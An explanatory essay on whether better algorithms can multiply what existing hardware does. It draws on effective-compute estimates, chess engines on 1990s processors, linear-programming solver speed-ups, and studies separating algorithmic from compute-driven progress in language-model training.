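# Can better algorithms rapidly multiply what existing hardware can do, and how would we know they already exist?

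## What it means for an algorithm to multiply existing hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computer, and two algorithms can reach the same answer with very different amounts of work. If a new algorithm halves the work, every machine that can run it does as much of that task as two machines did before. This matters a great deal in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers build their largest models on warehouses of specialised chips, which take years to plan and construct, while a laboratory can use a better training method on chips it already owns about as soon as it has written and tested the code. Forecasters disagree about how large such gains could be, how quickly they could arrive, and which of these algorithms already exist. Outsiders often cannot check whether a particular algorithm exists.

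### How computation becomes capability

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, a program runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of training. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. RL can make a model considerably more capable without improving its text prediction, so a lower pretraining loss is weak evidence about what the finished system can do.

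A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs in order to predict the loss of the next one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data grew. The other constants come from the fit. Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens takes about 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

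The equation implies steeply diminishing returns. If both exponents were 0.3, for example, doubling the compute and splitting the increase evenly between parameters and data would shrink the removable part of the loss (everything above E) by about 10%. Halving that part would take around a hundred times the compute.

### Effective compute

Suppose an old method reaches a given result with 2e24 FLOP and a new one reaches it with 1e24. A laboratory whose chips can deliver 1e24 FLOP in the time available can now get a result that used to require twice the chips. Its effective compute, meaning the computation the old method would need to match the new method's result, is 2e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Similarly, Ho and colleagues call one algorithm two times better than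 another when it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. This literature uses "algorithm" loosely; Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for instance, counts better training data as well as new procedures.

Doubling effective compute lowers the loss as much as doubling the number of chips would. In the illustration above, it cuts the removable part of the loss by about a tenth. One doubling is worth a lot of money to a company with a large chip budget, but it improves capability only modestly.

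To interpret a figure for effective compute, readers need to know the baseline (the older method) and the result that both methods have to reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute to decide which models to regulate, gives the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", which names both a reference model and a measure. Changing either one changes the number, sometimes drastically. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. A badly tuned baseline also distorts the figure, because it makes almost any new method look efficient.

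The gain can also depend on how much compute the developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. Each figure is correct at its own scale, but neither is the gain at the scale of a commercial model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single number for effective compute. Its developers acknowledge that this number leaves out scale dependence, among other things, but judge it a good enough simplification.

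### What a developer can do with the gain

A laboratory with a more efficient training method can reach the same performance for less money, or better performance on the same budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, though cheaper hardware also contributed to that fall.

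An algorithm can reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without improving the most capable models. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an example. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT for 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain depends on somebody having trained the larger model first, and it doesn't help the owner of the largest model go further with the same compute. *GATE* raises the broader possibility that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. It therefore helps to measure the two effects separately, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does by tracking the fall in compute at a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget.

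A developer may instead want to run more copies of a model at once. The number of copies the hardware can run depends on the compute each one uses, which can change independently of training compute. Training compute grows with parameters times data, while the compute needed to produce a token grows with parameters alone. Reaching the same loss with half the parameters and the same data therefore halves both, whereas halving only the data halves training compute but leaves each copy needing as much compute to run as before.

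Even without any such gain, the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. Producing a token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what training on a token takes. If a cluster finished the 1e24-FLOP run above in 100 days, it could run nearly 60,000 copies at ten tokens a second each, provided the chips worked as efficiently as they did in training. They are usually less efficient, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. For a given training time, the number of copies is proportional to the amount of training data, because the model's size cancels out. Under the same assumptions, a cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could run about a million copies.

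### A faster part and a faster whole

Many claims of a large speed-up concern one step of a longer process. Suppose a step takes 30% of the running time and a new algorithm halves it. The other 70% stays as it was and the improved step now takes 15%, so the whole runs 1/(0.70 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as fast. In general, if a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

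1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if the 30% step took no time, the whole would run only 1.43 times as fast. Improving a single step can double the speed of the whole only if that step originally took more than half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory's total compute budget. If a laboratory spends 60% of its compute on pretraining and the rest on RL and experiments, a method that doubles the efficiency of pretraining lets it do 1.43 times as much work with the same total. A new method can also add overhead that reduces the gain. For example, a training method that needs half as many steps but takes 10% longer per step gives a gain of 1.82 rather than 2.

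Effective compute counts operations, whereas a speed-doubling method would produce the same result on the same machines in half the time. Gains in the two can differ because, as *GATE* points out, some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not shorten that sequence. The difference may be small in practice. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that savings in FLOP tracked savings in clock time well.

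### Which algorithms are in hand

An idea for a better algorithm is different from a working method, but people often discuss them as though they were the same. It helps to separate four statuses an algorithm can have.

| Status | What someone can point to | In hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | An argument that such an algorithm could exist | No |
| Shown at small scale | A measured gain on small models | Only at that small scale |
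| Shown at the scale of use and repeated by others | The claimed gain in a full-size run, and the same gain in other people's runs | Yes |
| In routine use | Developers who rely on the method by default | Yes |

An algorithm is available if someone can run it today at the claimed scale and get the claimed gain. Otherwise, it is at most a possible future gain.

The hardest distinction to maintain is between how an algorithm performs at small scale and how it performs at the scale of use, because small experiments are cheap and often encouraging. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also miss a good method. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason at length would probably have been wasted effort on something as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019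 model, but became very important at the size of GPT-4. In either case, someone has to pay for a larger run to find out whether the method works at scale.

Forecasters can double-count the gain from an algorithm that is already in routine use. Ho and colleagues list several methods that have become familiar parts of language models, including FlashAttention, which computes one of the model's central operations while moving less data to and from memory. A laboratory that uses FlashAttention already has the benefit in its current results, so a forecaster who multiplies that laboratory's compute by the FlashAttention gain counts it twice.

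It also matters who holds the algorithm. Pilz and colleagues expected that the companies with the largest compute budgets, which employ many of the strongest researchers, might develop methods and keep them secret. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether such a method exists. One example dates from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with internal data from the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted what was driving the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that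 the information was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

The episode is decent evidence that Anthropic has something the public cannot see, but much weaker evidence for any particular algorithm, since METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Others cannot repeat a private method themselves, so replication has to take a different form, such as separate runs inside the company that an outside reviewer can inspect. Without that, outsiders can reasonably conclude only that the company may have such a method.

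### Hardware overhang

If better algorithms can multiply what chips do, the world may already have enough chips for much stronger AI and lack only the software. This situation is called a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, explains that it could matter because once one powerful system existed, its owners could use existing hardware to run many more almost at once. If the software instead arrived while suitable hardware was still expensive, the first powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

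Writers have also used "overhang" in other senses, some of them close to opposite. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it refers to how far leading laboratories could quickly raise capabilities, especially by scaling up their training compute. In that sense, the algorithms already exist and what is missing is a bigger training run. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a five-year ban on AI progress and developers would train far larger systems as soon as it ended. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) uses the term for the number of copies that could be run, and estimates that the hardware behind a human-level language model could run a million or more. That estimate is not far from the result of the rough arithmetic above. *Taboo “compute overhang”* found no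 consensus among these usages and recommended that people define the term each time or drop it.

That post also dismissed one common meaning, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, as not useful. The discussion beneath it explained that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement has little meaning until someone specifies the methods. One commenter replied that the idea still makes sense as the probability that researchers are one or a few findable insights away from needing far less compute. That seems right, but the question is then no longer about hardware. Counting the world's chips cannot show whether the missing insight is merely conceivable or whether someone has already made it work on a small model.

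## New programs on old computers: chess and linear programming

Once a better program exists, researchers can check how much an older computer could have done with it by running it on that computer, or on a modern one slowed to the same speed. They have done this for chess and for linear programming, which is used to make many airline schedules and refinery plans. In both fields, the later programs did far more with the same hardware.

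### Stockfish on a 486

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that IBM had built only for chess. In August 2020 the researcher Michael Hippke asked how much hardware a modern program would have needed to play as well as Deep Blue. He used Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 that examines huge numbers of possible sequences of moves and scores each position with a formula that programmers had tuned.

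Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. He had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each speed. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three-quarters of the points. He then used published processor speeds, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), to work out which year's computers could have run Stockfish at each speed. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4 at 100 MHz, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. On these figures, a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did.

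Engines that use neural networks can beat classical programs on modern hardware, but they did less well on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, one such engine, reached a rating of about 3000 on the equivalent of a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish needed about half as much compute for the same rating. A neural network does a great deal of arithmetic on every position. Graphics processors do much of it in parallel, which a processor from the 1990s could not. Hippke also thought that a large network might not run at all on an old machine. A commenter replied that it could still run, though slowly, if the program loaded one layer at a time.

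### How well the estimate holds up

Hippke concluded that future algorithms would probably get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. That conclusion combines a measurement of the past with a much weaker guess about the future.

MIPS ratings overstated how fast old processors could run chess programs. A Pentium rated at 282 MIPS examined 5,626 positions a second, or about 20 per MIPS, whereas a recent AMD processor managed about 47 per MIPS. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke therefore switched to speeds measured by running Stockfish on old processors. This moved his estimate of the hardware Stockfish needed to match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The best PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. Hippke put the error in matching speeds to years at "a factor of a few". If processors doubled in speed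 every 18 months, a factor of four corresponds to three years, which is as large as the correction itself. The exact year is therefore uncertain, but a good home computer from the mid-to-late 1990s seems to have been fast enough for Stockfish to play at Kasparov's level.

Commenters also asked about memory. Hippke had given Stockfish a gigabyte, which almost no 486 owner had, but he later reported that the amount of memory changed its rating by only a few points. Differences between instruction sets (the basic operations a processor can carry out) probably bias the result the other way, by making Stockfish slower on old processors than it could be. People had to recompile it before it would run on very old ones, and Hippke thought that adapting it properly might make it a few times faster.

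In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he also tried the opposite, running an old program on new hardware. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish, so he could not tell how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast. That extra speed closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, and he credited algorithms with the remaining 50–70%. He tested only very fast games. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives hardware a larger role and attributes 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power.

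The split between hardware and software gains also depends on how strong the program has to be. One commenter estimated from Hippke's graphs that modern software would have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000 times. At the playing strength of 2015, software matters more, because the old programs could not realistically reach that level on any amount of hardware.

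The experiment doesn't confirm the guess about today's hardware. As another commenter pointed out, it shows that chess had a hardware overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, but not that it has one now, since programmers may have found most of the available gains in the meantime. Hippke himself suspected diminishing returns from further improvements on a 486. Extending the result to AI in general is riskier still. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, one participant objected that chess is far from typical of the problems AI researchers study. The argument for using chess was that it has an unusually long history and consistent measures of performance, which make it easy to study but are no reason to expect the same gain elsewhere. The estimate of two to three orders of magnitude is therefore a possible future gain.

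### The 43-million-fold speed-up

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of a production plan, where the quantity is a weighted sum of the variables and each constraint limits another such sum. A mixed-integer program, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send out, is usually much harder to solve.

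In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its main example, from the optimisation researcher Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this roughly 43-million-fold speedup to processors and a factor of about 43,000 to algorithms.

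These numbers match a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Robert Bixby, who helped develop two leading commercial solvers, ran three versions of the solver CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, using a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the newest was about 43,500 times as fast as the oldest. The 82 years appears to be 29.8 days multiplied by the estimated factor of 1,000 for hardware. The algorithmic part of the claim was therefore measured, but on only one problem.

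The three versions used the same basic algorithm, the simplex method that George Dantzig proposed in 1947, and the gain came from carrying out its steps better. The method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the result as it goes.

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) makes a broader comparison, over a whole set of linear programs. Between 1988 and 2004, algorithms became about 3,300 times as fast and machines about 1,600 times as fast. Algorithms still improved more than machines, but their gain was about a thirteenth of the one in the council's example. The 3,300 figure may also be somewhat high, because Bixby tried three methods on each problem and counted only the fastest.

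Bixby tested twelve releases of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real mixed-integer programs, using identical machines. Multiplying the average speed-ups between successive releases gave a total factor of more than 29,000. By 2015, after further gains in the solver Gurobi, he put the total since 1991 at over 1.1 million. He estimated that a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a current machine. Bixby worked for the company that sells Gurobi, so independent results are useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from algorithms and hardware together, and credits many accumulated improvements rather than any one technique.

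Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which another research team did use old machines. The team tested programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Programs from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. This suggests that better algorithms contributed about as much as better computers to progress in that field over those two decades.

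### How typical these gains are

Chess and linear programming are well-known examples of algorithmic progress partly because they improved so much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and its authors knew of no related field with faster measured progress over that period. A forecaster who treats this rate as normal will expect too much progress from other algorithms.

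Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, criticised the council's report for generalising from linear solvers and looked for a fairer sample. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. They then compared the yearly gains with a standard measure of processor speed.

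| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half the algorithm families hardly improved, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first algorithm needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not.

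The gain grows with n because the old method's step count grows faster than the new one's. Suppose the old method checks all n entries in a list and the new one needs only log₂ n checks. For 16 entries, the new method does 4 checks instead of 16, so it is four times as fast. For a million entries, it does about 20 checks, so it is about 50,000 times as fast.

Improvements were also rarer than the yearly rates suggest. After its first algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 improvements. The first algorithm was often a brute-force method, a weak baseline that makes later gains look large. But the survey misses gains like those Bixby measured on the production-planning problem, because a faster version of the same simplex method does not change how the number of steps grows. It also leaves out approximate methods, including most of the ones developers use to train AI models, so its percentages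 do not apply directly to AI.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier and smaller study, found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware, mostly through small steps. That contribution is large, but much more ordinary than the council's example suggests.

### Problems with no room left

Some families stopped improving because their algorithms were already as good as possible. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of work. The classic example is sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

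Any algorithm that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so no future algorithm that sorts by comparing items can save more than about 2.5% of merge sort's worst-case comparisons. Programmers can still make each comparison faster or use other information about the items.

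Some families of algorithms reach their limit quickly. One problem in the survey is to find, in a list of n numbers, the consecutive run with the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to about n, and no substantial improvement was possible after that because an algorithm has to read all n numbers.

Nobody has a useful lower bound of this kind for playing chess at a given strength. A large further gain therefore remains conceivable, but the lack of a proof against it is not evidence that anyone will find it. Even a proven improvement may be useless in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 multiplies very large matrices in fewer steps than earlier methods, but the fixed overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of it or its successors. They found that such impractical improvements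 were not common in the algorithm families they could measure.

### When the gains became visible

Someone examining a 486 in 1994 could have measured its speed and memory exactly without learning that it could play chess at Kasparov's level, because nobody had yet written the program that would demonstrate it. Hippke and Bixby could measure the old machines' unused capacity only because they had the later software.

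Expert opinion was not much help either. According to Bixby, the general feeling in the mid-1980s was that the simplex method would not improve much further. Progress took off soon afterward. After 2004, progress in the standard linear-programming algorithms essentially stopped.

The clues were better for mixed-integer programming. Researchers had published promising ideas for some thirty years, and a few had modified commercial solvers to show that the ideas worked on real problems, but the companies selling solvers had used almost none of them. When the CPLEX developers systematically added them in 1998, the solver became more than ten times as fast in a single release. A well-informed observer could have expected a gain before then, but would have had trouble predicting its size. In Bixby's view, even the top researchers would not have believed the result possible.

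The old machines may also have been too slow for anyone to find the better programs on them. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and faster hardware lets researchers try more of them. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, often with about 30 seconds for a whole game. On Hippke's figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would take more than ten hours to examine as many positions as a 2020 desktop does in 30 seconds. A test of 1,000 such games would have taken it over a year. Programmers in 1995 could not have tested changes this way, though they could have played shallower games or used more machines.

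This may help explain why chess programs improved gradually even though the hardware could have supported much stronger play. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress, and Hippke suspected it was a quirk of the rating list used.

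## Language-model training from 2012 to 2025

Researchers measured progress in chess and linear programming by running old and new programs on the same machine. Doing the same for language models would mean retraining models of every size with each year's methods, which nobody can afford except at very small sizes. Instead, researchers usually estimate statistically, from published results, how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The two effects are hard to separate because training runs grew as methods improved. Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from about 2 times to 60 times, partly because they measure different things.

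### Estimating a yearly rate

Ho and colleagues produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models came with the details they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The team assumed that better methods make a model perform as though it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that both bonuses grow at a steady rate:

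N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are growth rates. With N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D, the scaling law predicts the loss of a model from any year, and the team chose the values of a and b that made the predictions best match the real losses. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 12 months and effective data every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

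The team's central estimate was also 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over 11 years, the gain compounds to about 700 times at the slow end of that interval and about 90 million times at the fast end. Even so, the team concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms had.

This approach assumes that a new method helps small and large models equally. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, and some versions in which the exponents varied fitted nearly as well as the one they chose. They therefore could not rule out that newer methods help large models more. Developers with more compute also tended to use better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, who found that correcting for this selection effect might make the estimate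 of algorithmic progress an order of magnitude smaller.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured capability with a single score combined from 38 benchmarks. The score can also reflect improvements made after pretraining. Models in the same family, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama, share a training recipe, so differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. Across three Llama families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that gain with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

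That figure of 6 times a year is very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20. Other estimates for the whole training process fall within that range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one of 3.5 times a year and another of 10.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has given a much higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year. This figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability.

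Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Suppose the best model of one year took 1e26 FLOP to train, and a year later another developer matches it with 1e25. The later model may have been distilled from a stronger one, which the leading developer could not do. The tenfold saving therefore doesn't show that the second developer could use 1e26 FLOP with the new method to get what the old method would have produced with 1e27.

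Distillation can keep lowering the cost of catching up even if the distillation method never improves. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, believes that distillation explains most of a separate trend, in which the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older flagship model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, better flagship into 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, but the second costs much less to run because it was distilled from a better model.

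The Rosetta Stone analysis excluded models known to be distilled. Its central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year when the comparison used the models that got the most out of their compute, whatever their size, instead of the most capable ones. A catch-up figure of 60 is therefore useful for predicting how soon other developers will be able to afford today's capabilities, but it would greatly overstate how far the leading laboratories could advance on the chips they already have.

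### What the individual improvements explain

The work of Ho and colleagues suggests that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible and measure how much each one contributed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025. In a series of ablation experiments, they started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

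| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each block | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
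| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and they shrink further in combination. The team built a "Retro" transformer with four of the older choices at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33 using fitted curves, or 2.7 using individual training runs. The researchers suggested that an old component can do more harm in a new design than in its original one, so an ablation can exaggerate the gain from its replacement. Multiplying published speed-ups risks the same error.

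Individual published speed-ups also tend to be too high. Papers that introduced an invention generally reported larger gains from it than the MIT team could reproduce or than later papers found when they used it as a comparison.

At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, made training about 7.9 times as efficient. The team then multiplied this by other papers' estimates for improvements it hadn't tested: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

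### A gain that grows with the training run

The missing factor came mostly from the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones in view. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each could reach with a given amount of compute, F:

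LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × F^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × F^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is E, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as F^0.39, where F is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in F multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. On these rounded fits, the advantage grows from roughly 6 times at 1e15 FLOP to nearly 40 times at 1e17 and over 3,000 times at 1e22. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, which suggests that the smaller inventions helped by about the same amount at every scale.

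The MIT team identified one other scale-dependent gain. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. For a budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, it recommends about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper from DeepMind showed that developers should use much more data, around 20 tokens per parameter. By the team's formula, this correction saves almost no compute at 1e19 FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 1e21 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP. Small experiments could hardly have revealed the mistake. Byrnes suggests that it lasted two years partly for this reason and partly because the large runs needed to find it were expensive.

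At a 2023 compute budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Together they give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, and the transformer and Chinchilla changes, which both depend on scale, together account for 88%.

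The total is much less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2e17 FLOP to train, so the total depends on extrapolating compute by a factor of about 60,000. The original version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives totals of 485 and 35,860. Few researchers have tried to tune the baseline, an LSTM, for large runs, and better settings might narrow its gap with the transformer. Similarly, a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference between SGD and newer optimisers for training transformers, after researchers had long thought SGD was far worse.

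These results mean that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline and on how quickly training runs grow. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs, their algorithms would still appear to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, because larger runs gain more from the switch. The MIT team calculated that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would seem to gain 63% a year against an LSTM baseline. The same models show a constant twofold gain when measured against an ordinary transformer.

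It is less clear how much of Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from this effect. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that their data include many models of different sizes and dates from after 2018. If later models of the same size were no better, the statistics should in principle show no progress. But compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that estimates of their separate effects are noisy in practice.

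Scale dependence also affects when an algorithm counts as already available. Anyone could run a transformer in 2018, but its several-hundredfold advantage over LSTMs existed only at training scales that nobody could yet afford.

### What happens when the hardware stays fixed

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what scale dependence could mean for someone with a fixed number of chips. In the usual model, capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

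C = A × T

Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers calculate it as C divided by T. In this model, an algorithm that is ten times better always does as much good as ten times the chips. As an extreme alternative, the economists considered

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help as before until A reaches T, after which they bring no further gain unless compute grows too. The table below uses arbitrary units.

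| A | T | Usual model: A × T | Scale-limited model: min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the scale-limited model, capability cannot exceed the square of compute, T. When T is 100, the limit is 10,000, so raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. If T then doubles, capability quadruples, because the larger run can use more of the improvement in A.

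The same model shows how a researcher could mistake growth in compute for progress in algorithms. If A stays at 1,000 while compute rises from 100 to 400, capability rises from 10,000 to 160,000, so C divided by T rises from 100 to 400. A researcher using the usual formula would report that algorithms had improved fourfold, even though they had not changed.

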